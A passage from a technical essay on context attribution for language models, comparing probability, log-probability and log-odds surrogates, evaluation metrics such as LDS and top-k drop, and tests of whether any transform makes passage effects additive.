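When both surrogates are scored in probability, the log-odds surrogate has an R² of 0.962 and the probability surrogate has 0.930. They leave 3.8% and 7.0% of the variation unexplained, so the log-odds surrogate is better by a factor of less than two. When each is scored on the scale it was fitted to, the log-odds surrogate has an R² of 0.997 and appears to leave 26 times less variation unexplained than the probability surrogate. Most of that difference comes from the denominator in R², which is the total variation. Passage A changes the log-odds by about 21, so any surrogate that gets this one effect roughly right will have a high R² on that scale.

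R² is also a poor check on whether predicted probabilities fall between 0 and 1. In case 1, R² was 0.91 even though the surrogate predicted a probability of 1.10.

R² is a fair way to compare the three surrogates within one column of the three-by-three table, because they share a denominator. It also helps when averaging over questions, since a long answer can vary by 60 units of log-odds and a short one by 3. In the ferry example, the log-odds surrogate has held-out R² values of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.82 in the three columns, while the probability surrogate has 0.70, −0.63 and 0.12. The negative value means the probability surrogate did worse than predicting the average log-probability for every mask.

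### Rank correlation ignores the scale of the outcome

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare methods that attribute a model's output to its training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted it to context passages. The analyst draws random masks and, for each one, adds up the scores of the passages it keeps. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured answer probabilities.

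The LDS is a Spearman correlation, so it depends only on the order of the values. If one mask gives a higher answer probability than another, it also gives a higher log-probability and higher log-odds, so the LDS is the same whichever of the three the analyst records as the outcome. The predictions don't need to be converted or clipped. The scale used in fitting still matters because it changes the surrogate's weights, which can change the order of its predictions.

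This treats the three surrogates equally, but it discards a lot of information. In the ferry example, the surrogates fitted to all eight masks on the three scales have the same LDS, 0.976, even though their held-out errors differ widely. The scores match because each surrogate swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking. The probability surrogate wrongly puts Calendar alone above Review alone, while the other two wrongly put Fares with Review above Fares with Calendar.

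The earlier example, in which four passages each add 3 to log-odds of −6, is more extreme. By symmetry the passages have equal weights on every scale, so all three surrogates rank the masks correctly, even though the one fitted to probability predicts values from −0.20 to 1.20. A high LDS for a surrogate fitted in log-odds is therefore weak evidence that effects add in log-odds, because they might add on some other scale that gives nearly the same ranking.

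If the answer's probability stays between 0.9990 and 0.9999 under every mask, the LDS gives these tiny differences the same importance as large ones, and the order may depend on rounding errors. The LDS is also noisy with few masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out "a few context ablations" to check whether a surrogate can be trusted, for example with the LDS. With ten test masks, the LDS of useless scores would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.33.

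### What the top-k log-probability drop rewards

The other common measure deletes the k highest-scoring passages from the full context and records how far the answer's log-probability falls. A larger drop counts as a better attribution.

In the ferry example, all three surrogates rank Fares first, so they tie at k = 1. At k = 2, the probability surrogate's top two sources are Fares and Calendar, and deleting them leaves "£12" with a probability of 0.10. The other two surrogates rank Fares and Review highest, and deleting those leaves it at 0.02. Deleting Fares and Review lowers the answer's score more on any scale, because both deletions start from the same probability of 0.95. But the drops differ by only 0.08 in probability, compared with 1.61 in log-probability (2.25 versus 3.86).

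For a single answer, then, the scale of the drop cannot change which surrogate wins. It can once the analyst averages over several answers. Suppose two surrogates, X and Y, each choose one passage to delete for each of two answers:

| | Full context | After X's deletion | After Y's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of answer 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
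| Average drop in probability | | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average drop in log-probability | | 1.10 | 2.94 |

X changes the probability more because it nearly eliminates a likely answer, while Y changes the log-probability more because it makes an unlikely answer 200 times less likely.

Averaging drops in log-probability favours surrogates fitted to log-probability, because the fit and the average give the most weight to the same differences. Surrogates fitted to log-odds should do almost as well on improbable answers, but for nearly certain answers their fit gives weight to differences that barely affect log-probability. An analyst can reduce this bias by also reporting the average drop in probability, or by counting the answers for which each surrogate produces the larger drop, since that count is the same on every scale.

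### The published reasons for using log-odds

ContextCite's use of log-odds goes back to research on training data. Ilyas and colleagues considered four outputs for an image classifier: whether it was right, its probability for the correct class, the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability), and the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class.

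They chose the margin partly because correctness saturates. More than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were either always classified correctly or always misclassified, no matter which training images the model had seen, so a surrogate had no variation in correctness to predict.

Their other reason came from an experiment. They trained 200 models on the same random subset of the training images and tested, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs were normally distributed. For correctness, probability and loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image. For the margin, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for normal data. Normally distributed errors are a standard assumption of least squares.

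This is a reason to expect well-behaved noise, but not additive effects. Ilyas and colleagues say the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for least-squares regression to work. The test also has no direct counterpart for deleted passages, where repeated runs do not vary the way retrained classifiers do. A passage surrogate's errors come almost entirely from non-additive effects and from having too few masks.

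On new subsets of the training images, the margin surrogates' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of models trained on those subsets. But Ilyas and colleagues fitted each surrogate to outputs from at least 150,000 trained models. Each training image also usually has a small effect, whereas a prompt may contain two passages that together determine the answer.

Park and colleagues replaced the margin with log-odds in *TRAK*. They expect linear surrogates to approximate log-odds well, citing results from Ilyas and colleagues and a theoretical paper, and they regard the earlier margin as an approximation to log-odds. The approximation is good when one rival class is much more probable than the other rivals. They also warn that a poor choice of output limits every additive attribution method, because no set of scores can predict an output well if no weighted sum describes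 it well. Their ablation experiments vary other parts of the method, such as the number of trained models and the terms in its formula, but not the output.

In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify their choice of scale only by noting that probabilities are bounded. This is a sound objection to predicted probabilities such as −0.27, but many other transforms also remove the bounds, so the argument doesn't show which one to use.

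*Learning to Attribute with Attention* keeps the log-odds for a related reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn one coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, maximising the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects. They call log-odds "more natural for measuring linear correlation". Converting the measured outcomes from probabilities to log-odds changes Pearson correlation but not Spearman correlation, so the choice of scale affects what the method learns. They evaluate the method with the LDS and the drop from deleting five passages, but the methods they compare it with differ in much more than the output scale.

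### Evidence that effects add in log-odds

The most direct evidence for passages comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who fitted log-odds surrogates to 256 masks for random examples from a news summarisation dataset and two question-answering datasets, and plotted predicted against actual log-odds. They describe the surrogates as "broadly faithful" but give no R² for these fits.

They also measured prediction error on held-out masks, as in the protocol above, but they used it to compare LASSO with ordinary least squares. Both regressions used log-odds.

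The LDS was high across their main benchmarks, which used sentences as passages. It was lower when they deleted single words, on questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. They suggest two explanations. An answer may depend on many individual words, which makes a sparse surrogate harder to learn from few masks, or words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which makes any additive surrogate less accurate. More masks would help only with the first problem.

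In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) report a larger set of measurements on the wording of prompts. They fitted additive models to the log-odds between two possible answers and found a median held-out R² of about 0.75, with values from roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

These results make log-odds a reasonable default, but they do not show that it is better than log-probability on passages, especially since ContextCite's tests attribute whole sentences of the response. Many such sentences are improbable under every mask, which makes the two scales nearly identical. In one summarisation example the largest weight is 34.3, so the sentence must have been extremely improbable under some masks, and a good fit there would support log-probability just as well.

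### Methods that fit log-probability

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, fit an additive model to the answer's average log-probability per token. Their method, CAMAB, chooses masks one at a time by drawing a set of passage weights from a probability distribution and keeping every passage whose weight is positive. It updates the distribution after each run, so the masks increasingly favor passages that seem to support the answer. ContextCite instead keeps each passage with probability one half.

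One experiment compared CAMAB with ContextCite and with Kernel SHAP, a regression method for estimating Shapley values, which was also applied to average log-probability. Each method could call the model 40 times. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, deleting the passage that each method ranked highest lowered the average log-probability by 0.521 for CAMAB, 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite.

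The two methods that fitted log-probability beat the one that fitted log-odds, on a measure in units of log-probability. The scale may have contributed to the difference, but the methods also chose their masks differently and used different regressions. Pan and colleagues suspect that LASSO needs more masks than the budget allowed.

Their second measure does not use log-probability. It deletes the top passages, lets the model write a new answer, and computes the BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, between the new answer and the original. Lower similarity means that the deleted passages mattered more. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the two measures disagree about SHAP and ContextCite:

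| Passages deleted | Log-probability drop, SHAP | Log-probability drop, ContextCite | Similarity, SHAP | Similarity, ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 0.541 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.867 | 0.375 | 0.370 |

SHAP is clearly better by log-probability drop, and ContextCite is slightly better by similarity. This would be expected if log-probability drop favours methods fitted to log-probability, but the differences in similarity are small, and SHAP led on both measures for the other two datasets. CAMAB beat both methods on HotpotQA by either measure.

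Cohen-Wang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, with ContextCite's regression producing larger drops than Kernel SHAP. The two studies used different models and implementations, and possibly different targets, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to the scale.

Pan and colleagues also give a practical reason for their choice, which is that commercial providers often return log-probabilities for an answer's tokens but not the model's full output, which ContextCite's official program requires. The log-odds scale itself doesn't require the full output, because an analyst can compute the whole answer's log-odds from its token log-probabilities, although the provider would have to report enough digits for answers that are nearly certain.

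### An experiment that changed only the score

Unlike the comparison between CAMAB and ContextCite, Nguyen's experiment, described earlier, changed only the score to be explained. The token rankings for log-probability and probability had a correlation of 0.47. The ranking for the answer token's raw score had a correlation of 0.57 with the log-probability ranking and 0.62 with the probability ranking.

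Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path of inputs. At any single point on the path, the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Because p is the same positive number for every token, probability and log-probability give the same token ranking at that point. Their averages over the path can give different rankings, because probability gives more weight to points where the answer is likely. A surrogate's weights differ between scales for a similar reason.

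The figure of 0.47 may exaggerate the effect of the score, because Integrated Gradients was numerically unreliable on this model. The attributions should add up to the total change in the score. In a test on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 121% of that change with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. Some of the reordering could therefore be numerical error. An experiment with passage masks would avoid this problem, because the three targets come from the same model runs.

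### The comparison that is missing

None of the experiments described here fits surrogates for probability, log-probability and log-odds on the same passage masks and scores all three on held-out masks. The evidence for log-odds on passages comes from fits on that scale alone. The comparisons with methods that use log-probability also change the masks and the regression.

A useful test would need short answers, or single tokens such as the price in the ferry question, whose probabilities range from near 0 to near 1. It would also need contexts whose passages combine in different ways. Log-probability should do best when an answer needs several steps and each passage helps with a different one, and log-odds when the passages are independent pieces of evidence. All three scales may do badly when several passages each state the answer outright, so log(1−p) would be worth adding as a fourth row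 and column. Anyone who has saved the log-probabilities from a ContextCite experiment on short answers could run most of this test without calling the model again.

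## Testing whether any transform can remove an interaction

Even if three or four scales all fit poorly, another scale might fit well. The order of the answer probabilities often shows whether one could. A strictly increasing transform can change the gaps between probabilities but not their order, so if the order itself conflicts with additive effects, no such transform can remove the interaction.

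Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for memory research. Psychologists measured how often people recalled an item to learn about the quality of the stored information, which they could not observe. In an invented example, recall falls faster over time in one condition than in a second. Loftus drew four rising curves relating quality to recall, all consistent with the same data. Under two of the curves, quality also falls faster in the first condition. Under another it falls equally fast in both, and under the last it falls more slowly in the first.

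Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of a removable interaction. Over 100 km, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. They also classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and found only four that were clearly not removable by any increasing transform.

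The underlying theory is conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey axiomatised in 1964. It gives the conditions under which a set of ordered outcomes has an additive representation. For passages, such a representation consists of a strictly increasing h, an intercept and one weight per passage that together make the linear formula exact for every mask.

### The rule for two passages

With two passages, some strictly increasing h makes the effects additive if and only if the pairs {f11, f00} and {f10, f01} contain the same values, or one pair has both a lower minimum and a higher maximum than the other.

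To prove this, start from what additivity requires:

h(f11) + h(f00) = h(f10) + h(f01)

Suppose such an h exists. If the two pairs have the same minimum, cancelling it leaves equal maximums, so the pairs are the same. If one pair has a lower minimum, its maximum must be higher to give the same sum, so the other pair lies strictly between its two values.

For the converse, any h works if the pairs are the same. Otherwise, call the outer values x and y and the inner values m₁ and m₂, so that x < m₁ ≤ m₂ < y. Choose any increasing values for h(x), h(m₁) and h(m₂), with h(m₁) = h(m₂) if m₁ = m₂, and set h(y) = h(m₁) + h(m₂) − h(x). Then h(y) > h(m₂) because h(m₁) > h(x), so h is still increasing. Straight lines between these points, extended to 0 and 1, define h everywhere else.

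In other words, each passage must move the answer's probability in the same direction (up, down or not at all) whether or not the other passage is present. The table applies this rule to five cases.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Yes |
| A supports, B opposes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Exact redundancy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
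| Exact joint necessity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| B's effect changes sign | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |

Under exact redundancy, B raises the probability when A is absent and does nothing when A is present. No increasing h can remove this interaction, because it can't turn a rise into no change. The same is true of exact joint necessity, where B raises the probability only when A is present. In the last row, B raises the probability by 0.20 when A is absent and lowers it by 0.20 when A is present.

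The weights of an additive surrogate give a quick version of the test. If w is A's least-squares weight and c is the interaction contrast, A's effect is w − c/2 without B and w + c/2 with B. These effects have the same sign when w is larger in size than c/2. A nonzero interaction is therefore removable exactly when c/2 is smaller in size than both A's and B's weights. This holds on whichever scale the analyst used. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) make the general point for psychologists that, of the two main effects and the interaction in such a design, the smallest is always uninterpretable.

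### Near-ties and absurd transforms

Real passages rarely produce exact ties. Two passages that both state the fare might give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94 alone. The rule classes their interaction as removable if they give 0.96 together, but not if they give 0.95. Wagenmakers and colleagues call the tied cases "borderline nonremovable" and warn against relying on them near a floor or ceiling, where small differences are hard to detect. With a language model, the main risk is rounding, so an analyst should compare accurately computed log-odds before declaring a tie.

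The opposite mistake is to take "removable" at face value. Suppose the answer has probability 0.02 with neither passage, 0.021 with either one and 0.95 with both. The outer pair is {0.02, 0.95}, so a suitable transform exists. It has to satisfy

h(0.95) − h(0.021) = h(0.021) − h(0.02)

To remove the interaction, a transform must make the step from 0.021 to 0.95 no larger than the step from 0.02 to 0.021. The first step is 929 times as large as the second in probability, 136 times in log-odds (6.79 against 0.05), and 78 times in log-probability. A transform that made them equal would make almost every other effect in the context disappear. For example, a third passage that raised the answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.90 would get practically no credit.

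The case for removability also depends on a difference of 0.05 in log-odds, which rounding in the model's raw scores alone can produce. An analyst should call these passages jointly necessary, even if a transform could technically remove their interaction. By comparison, with Review absent, Fares adds 3.75 to the log-odds of "£12" without Calendar and 5.28 with it. A transform has to equalize effects that differ by a factor of only 1.4, and log-probability nearly does.

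A useful middle position between fixing the scale and allowing any increasing transform is to assume only the general shape of the curve relating two scales. Loftus points out that this can be enough to determine an interaction's direction. Log-probability is a strictly concave function of log-odds, so if two supporting passages have a zero or positive contrast in log-probability, they must have a positive contrast in log-odds. The same holds for any other scale of which log-probability is a strictly concave function.

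### Why more passages make the test stricter

With more passages, a single h has to remove every interaction. Suppose an answer has probability 0.10 with no passages. Either A or B alone raises it to 0.50, and the two together raise it to 0.55. Either C or D alone raises it to 0.15, and the two together also raise it to 0.55.

Each pair passes the two-passage rule, but no strictly increasing transform h can remove both interactions. Removing the interaction between A and B requires 2h(0.50) = h(0.10) + h(0.55), and removing the one between C and D requires 2h(0.15) = h(0.10) + h(0.55), so h(0.50) would have to equal h(0.15).

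| Scale | Contrast, A and B | Contrast, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Log-probability | −1.51 | +0.89 |
| −log(1−p) | −0.48 | +0.58 |
| Log-odds | −2.00 | +1.47 |

On any scale, the contrast for C and D exceeds the contrast for A and B by 2[h(0.50) − h(0.15)], which is always positive. C and D therefore reinforce each other more (or duplicate each other less) than A and B do, and no change of scale can make both contrasts zero.

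For any number of passages, an additive representation exists exactly when the passages can be weighted so that the total weight kept ranks the masks in the same order as their answer probabilities, ties included. If a representation exists, its weights give this order because h is increasing. If such weights exist, we can define h at each measured probability as the total weight of the passages kept. This h is increasing because the two orders match, and any increasing curve can connect the measured points.

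The ferry example fails this test. Without Fares, "£12" is more probable with Review than with Calendar (0.10 against 0.02), so an additive fit must give Review the larger weight. With Fares, it is more probable with Calendar than with Review (0.80 against 0.60), so Calendar must have the larger weight. No transform can therefore make the effects of all three passages additive, even though every passage raises the probability in every setting and each pair on its own passes the two-passage rule.

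This explains why each surrogate in the earlier comparison swapped a pair of neighbouring masks in its ranking. Any additive surrogate must misplace at least one pair there. When an analyst has run every mask and there are no ties, scores can reach a linear datamodeling score of exactly 1 only if some single transform makes the effects add.

Sometimes no single swap reveals the conflict. Loftus gives two tables of invented data, and one can read them as nine of the sixteen masks for four passages:

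| | No C or D | C | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A or B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The values rise along every row and column, but their order still contains a conflict. A alone gives 0.45 and C alone gives 0.35, so A has a larger weight than C. With A and C present, adding B gives 0.70 and adding D gives 0.65, so B has a larger weight than D. A and B together should therefore give more than C and D together, but they give 0.50 against 0.55. This violates a condition that conjoint measurement calls double cancellation. In the other table, C and D together give 0.40 instead of 0.55, which removes the conflict, and weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D put all nine masks in the right order.

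### Running the test on real passages

Fully checking the order requires running every combination of the passages, which is practical only for a few. An analyst can take the four or five highest-scoring passages from a first surrogate and run all their masks with the rest of the context held fixed. Five passages need 32 runs, about as many as the first surrogate. The result applies only to that fixed context. Keeping the rest of the context may push the answer so close to certainty that many masks give tied outputs, so the runs are worth repeating with the rest deleted.

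Choosing passages by weight can miss one that interacts with others. In the table of five cases, the passage whose effect changes sign has an average effect of exactly zero, so it would never be chosen. The analyst should include any passage that seems to qualify or contradict another, whatever its weight.

The check that takes the least work is for reversed order. The first step is to compare every two masks that differ only in one passage, to see whether that passage's effect ever changes direction. With five passages, this takes 80 comparisons. The second step is to take every pair of passages and compare keeping one with keeping the other, under each setting of the remaining passages. This takes another 80 comparisons, and the reversal in the ferry example shows up here.

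A linear program covers everything else, including double cancellation. It looks for weights such that, whenever mask v has a clearly higher answer probability than mask u,

w₁(v₁ − u₁) + … + w_k(v_k − u_k) ≥ 1

Here k is the number of passages on the shortlist, and the 1 on the right only sets the units of the weights. With 32 masks there are at most 496 inequalities, which a standard solver solves quickly. "Clearly higher" should mean a difference in log-odds larger than the model's numerical error; otherwise a meaningless near-tie may decide the outcome. If no weights satisfy the inequalities, no transform makes the effects add. If some do, the transform they imply may still be absurd, so the analyst also needs to know how much of the misfit a smooth curve explains.

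### Tukey's test for a common curve

Tukey's one-degree-of-freedom test, published in 1949, was the first test for interaction in a two-way table with one measurement per cell. Ai Shiha and Yang write in *A Method of Testing Interaction in a Single Replicate Two-Way* that Tukey did not assume any particular kind of interaction. Later statisticians derived the test from a model in which the interaction is a constant times the product of the two main effects, and the test has relatively good power to detect interactions of that form.

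Curvature in the output scale produces this pattern because, as in the sign rule, bending an additive score gives each pair of passages a contrast of roughly the curvature times the product of their effects, with the same curvature for every pair. *Multilocus Association Testing of Quantitative Traits Based on Partial Least-Squares Analysis* uses an extension of Tukey's model to many genetic variants, in which one parameter scales the products for all pairs. For passages, the analyst fits the additive surrogate, adds its squared predictions as another column and refits.

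These are the results for the eight ferry masks:

| Scale | Variance the additive fit misses | Share of that explained by the squared predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9.5% | 73% |
| Log-probability | 7.9% | 73% |
| Log-odds | 4.4% | 5% |

Most of the misfit in probability and in log-probability comes from a common curve, which bends in opposite directions on the two scales. Log-odds removes nearly all of the bend, but leaves an average contrast of +1.80 for Fares and Calendar and −0.87 for Fares and Review. All three weights are positive, so a common curve would give every pair a contrast of the same sign. These contrasts have opposite signs, so the two interactions are specific to the passages involved.

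The usual significance test is of little use here because the measurements have almost no noise, but the share of the misfit that the squared predictions explain is informative. A low share doesn't always mean that the scale is right. In the earlier context, where four passages each add 3 to log-odds that start at −6, the probabilities follow a symmetric S and the squared predictions explain none of the misfit. Adding the cubed predictions would detect the S shape.

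The extra column should go into the additive surrogate before any terms for particular pairs. Frånberg, Strawbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and general tests of genetic interaction for genome-wide association studies*, show that a similar test of the link function is not appropriate for jointly testing a set of interaction parameters. A surrogate with every interaction term reproduces the data exactly on any scale, so it leaves no misfit for a curve to explain. They also warn that a wrong link function produces false interactions at a rate that increases with sample size, and that replication does not protect against them. Using more masks would therefore only make a spurious interaction look more certain.

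### Estimating the curve together with the weights

If a common curve explains much of the misfit, the analyst can estimate it instead of choosing among fixed scales such as log-odds or the noisy-OR's log(1−p). The model is

f(v) ≈ g(b + w₁v₁ + … + w_k v_k)

where g is increasing and is the inverse of h. Two extra parameters go a long way. Let the slope of h at probability p be 1/(p^r (1−p)^t). Setting r = t = 0 gives probability, r = 1 and t = 0 gives log-probability, r = 0 and t = 1 gives −log(1−p), and r = t = 1 gives log-odds. Values in between give intermediate scales. For each r and t on a grid, the analyst transforms the measured probabilities, fits the weights and converts the predictions back. The comparison should use errors on one common scale, such as probability.

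Kruskal proposed a freer method for factorial experiments, which searches all monotone transforms for the one that leaves the smallest residual sum of squares after fitting additive effects. The search is guaranteed to improve the fit somewhat, so the analyst must allow for it. Birnbaum (1982) criticised a procedure that transformed each replicate of an experiment to fit the theory as closely as possible, then tested for interactions as though no parameters had been estimated. For a long time there was no statistical test of whether a monotone transform could remove an interaction. In *The monotonic linear model*, Dunn and Anderson (2024) developed one for experiments with sampling noise.

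For passages, the natural safeguard is to test the surrogate on masks that were not used to fit it. Suppose an analyst holds out the ferry mask that keeps Fares and Calendar. Review ranks above Calendar in the other seven masks, so any weights that order those masks correctly place Fares with Calendar above Fares alone and below Fares with Review. Any increasing curve that fits the seven masks therefore gives a prediction between 0.30 and 0.60, but the actual probability is 0.80. Holding out Fares with Review instead gives a prediction between 0.80 and 0.95, but the actual probability is 0.60. A more flexible curve can't fix either error if it is still increasing and fits the other masks.

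### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists distinguish interactions between particular mutations from global epistasis, a curve that affects all mutations. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* defines global epistasis as an additive trait passed through a nonlinear function to give the observed fitness. This definition has the same form as the model above.

The seven data sets that Sailer and Harms examined each had the full set of combinations of five or six mutations or close to it. For each data set, they fitted a power curve from the additive predictions, P, to the observed values:

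observed ≈ ((P + A)^λ − 1) / (λG^(λ−1)) + B

Here A and B shift the curve, λ controls its bend, and G is the geometric mean of P + A. They applied the inverse of the fitted curve to straighten the data, then estimated the interactions again.

In a data set on bacteria with variants of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, correcting for a power curve reduced two large pairwise interactions to almost zero, though the original study had treated both as important for how the enzyme evolves. Six of the 27 interaction coefficients changed sign. The curve came from how the original researchers had processed the data. They had converted ranked measurements into fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution, and the power curve recovered that distribution.

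All seven data sets still had statistically significant interactions among four or more mutations after straightening, although Sailer and Harms had expected that straightening might explain the complex interactions away. Interactions among three or more mutations accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, averaging 12.7%. Researchers may have measured and published these data sets because they were unusual, so the percentages may not be typical even in genetics.

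Later methods estimate the curve and the mutation effects together. *MoCHI* jointly fits single-mutation effects, pairwise interactions and a curve made from a sum of sigmoids. One of its test cases has 3,072 versions of a stretch of a human gene. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* estimates a curve jointly with additive effects. It also fits specific interactions separately and finds real signal in those involving up to three mutations. An analyst with 32 masks has far less data and should keep the curve simple.

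### What a flexible curve can hide

If Calendar, Review and Fares have weights of 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight masks has a different total, from 0 to 7. A curve flexible enough to rise and fall can then pass through all eight probabilities, whatever they are. This leaves no residual, so the fit shows no specific interactions. Sailer and Harms make the same point about a polynomial with enough terms, which would attribute all the variation to scale.

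Even a curve that is required to rise can hide an interaction. With the same three weights, the best rising curve has only one conflict, between Fares with Calendar and Fares with Review, and it assigns 0.70 to both. Its R² in probability is 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the log-odds surrogate after conversion, but it uses a separate height for almost every mask. It also absorbs the interaction between Calendar and Fares, in which Calendar adds 0.01 to the probability without Fares and 0.50 with it. An analyst who looked only at the residuals would miss this interaction, which is the most informative one in the context.

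It therefore helps to have an independent reason for the curve. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, criticise a reanalysis of 20 protein data sets partly on this ground. They accept a global curve where biochemistry predicts one, for instance when mutations change a protein's folding energy and the experiment measures the fraction of protein that has folded. In many of the 20 data sets, however, the measurement was already an energy, and they argue that adding a curve there can distort the biological interpretation.

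The softmax in a language model is a reason to expect a curved relationship between scores and probabilities, but it gives much less reason to expect further curvature on the log-odds scale. If an estimated curve departs strongly from log-odds, the analyst can keep it fixed and test it on other questions put to the same model, refitting only the weights. The curve should still fit if it reflects how the model turns evidence into probability. If it fits only the context it was estimated from, it has probably absorbed interactions between particular passages.

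## What to do when no single transform works

Some passages are exact substitutes for each other, and others are useful only together. No increasing transform can make their effects additive, so an analyst has to change the surrogate or the masks instead. The weights of an additive surrogate don't show whether this is necessary.

Suppose one context contains two passages that each state the Sunday ferry fare. The probability of "£12" is 0.02 with neither passage and 0.95 with either one or both. A second context has a price list and a calendar, each useless without the other, so the probability is 0.95 with both and 0.02 otherwise. In each context, the log-odds take only two values, which differ by 6.84.

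| | Redundant pair | Jointly necessary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither, one, both | −3.89, 2.94, 2.94 | −3.89, −3.89, 2.94 |
| Least-squares weight of each passage | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Predicted probability with neither, one, both | 0.10, 0.77, 0.99 | 0.004, 0.10, 0.77 |
| R² | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Interaction contrast | −6.84 | +6.84 |
| Drop from deleting one passage | 0 | 6.84 |

Each weight is an average effect, and each passage has an effect of 6.84 in one setting and 0 in the other. The contexts differ in which setting has the 6.84 effect, but the averages are the same, so the weights are too. R² doesn't distinguish the contexts either. It is 0.67 on every scale because there are only two distinct outputs.

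The contrasts have opposite signs, as they would on any other increasing scale. Leave-one-out deletions also separate the two cases. If two passages have large weights but deleting either one from the full prompt hardly changes the log-odds, they are probably redundant. The drop in probability is a poor substitute, because saturation can make it small even for passages that are not redundant.

### More copies get less credit in total

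With m redundant copies, a copy has an effect only when all the others are absent. That happens in one of the 2^(m−1) settings of the other copies, so each copy gets a weight of 6.84/2^(m−1).

| Copies | Weight of each | Sum of weights | R² | Chance that none of 32 random masks deletes every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.42 | 6.84 | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
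| 4 | 0.85 | 3.42 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Two copies of a fact split the credit evenly, but with more copies most of the credit disappears. With four copies, the surrogate predicts a probability of 0.69 when all of them are removed, but the actual probability is 0.02. With eight copies, a sample of 32 masks will usually include none that removes every copy, so the log-odds never change and every weight is zero. Even with unlimited masks, ContextCite's usual penalty would reduce a weight of 0.05 to 0.01. A fact that the context repeats often enough can therefore appear to have no influence on the answer.

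The same formula gives the weights of m passages that are all needed for the answer. The answer then almost never has high probability under random masks, because a typical mask deletes at least one of these passages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear approximation breaks down when many sources contain the same information, because the answer would then change only if all of them were missing. They suggest checking the surrogate on a few held-out masks, which works for two or three copies. With eight copies, the held-out masks, like the training masks, will probably all keep at least one copy, so a surrogate with all weights at zero will predict the held-out outputs perfectly.

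### How often models fall back on a copy

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDFs with charts and tables, for which earlier researchers had marked the region containing the answer. For about one in five questions, and about half of those on financial reports, another region stated the required fact with the same value. The true rates are probably higher, because an AI model did the labelling and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies.

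They then tested the effect of hiding the marked region. Each model saw six pages, including the marked page and the page with the copy, and answered the question with nothing hidden, with only the marked region hidden, and with every known instance of the fact hidden. Across four models, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked region was hidden, and 20–53% stayed correct when every known instance was hidden.

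Between 41% and 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first deletion but not after the second. A leave-one-out test would have classified the marked region as unnecessary for those answers, even though they depended on the fact stated there. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers.

The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions whose copies they could locate. In two of the models, too many answers survived the deletion of facts that supposedly had no copy, often because the fact was still visible elsewhere. This would make the measured effect too small.

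The outcome was whether the answer was correct, so the result does not depend on a choice between probability and log-odds. But this outcome can miss partial effects. For example, hiding the marked region might have lowered the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.70 without changing the answer.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text of the same pages, with the language model Qwen3-4B, 128 masks and the default penalty. When the fact had a copy, the marked block scored about a third as much as it did without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All instances of the fact together scored about as much as a single block without a copy.

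This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that each instance of a fact gets half the full weight when there are two instances and a quarter when there are three. The agreement is loose, because the scores come from answers of different lengths and the ranking of blocks changed considerably between 64 and 128 masks. The experiment also ran into the precision problem described earlier. ContextCite's official program overflowed on very confident answers, so the token log-probabilities were summed in 64-bit arithmetic.

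Benchmarks can hide the problem by filtering out a larger share of the questions on which an additive method is likely to fail. One benchmark for locating answers in documents selects its target regions by deleting them one at a time and discards ambiguous cases. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had labelled, it kept 68% of those without a copy but only 37% of those with one.

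### A full set of masks for words in a question

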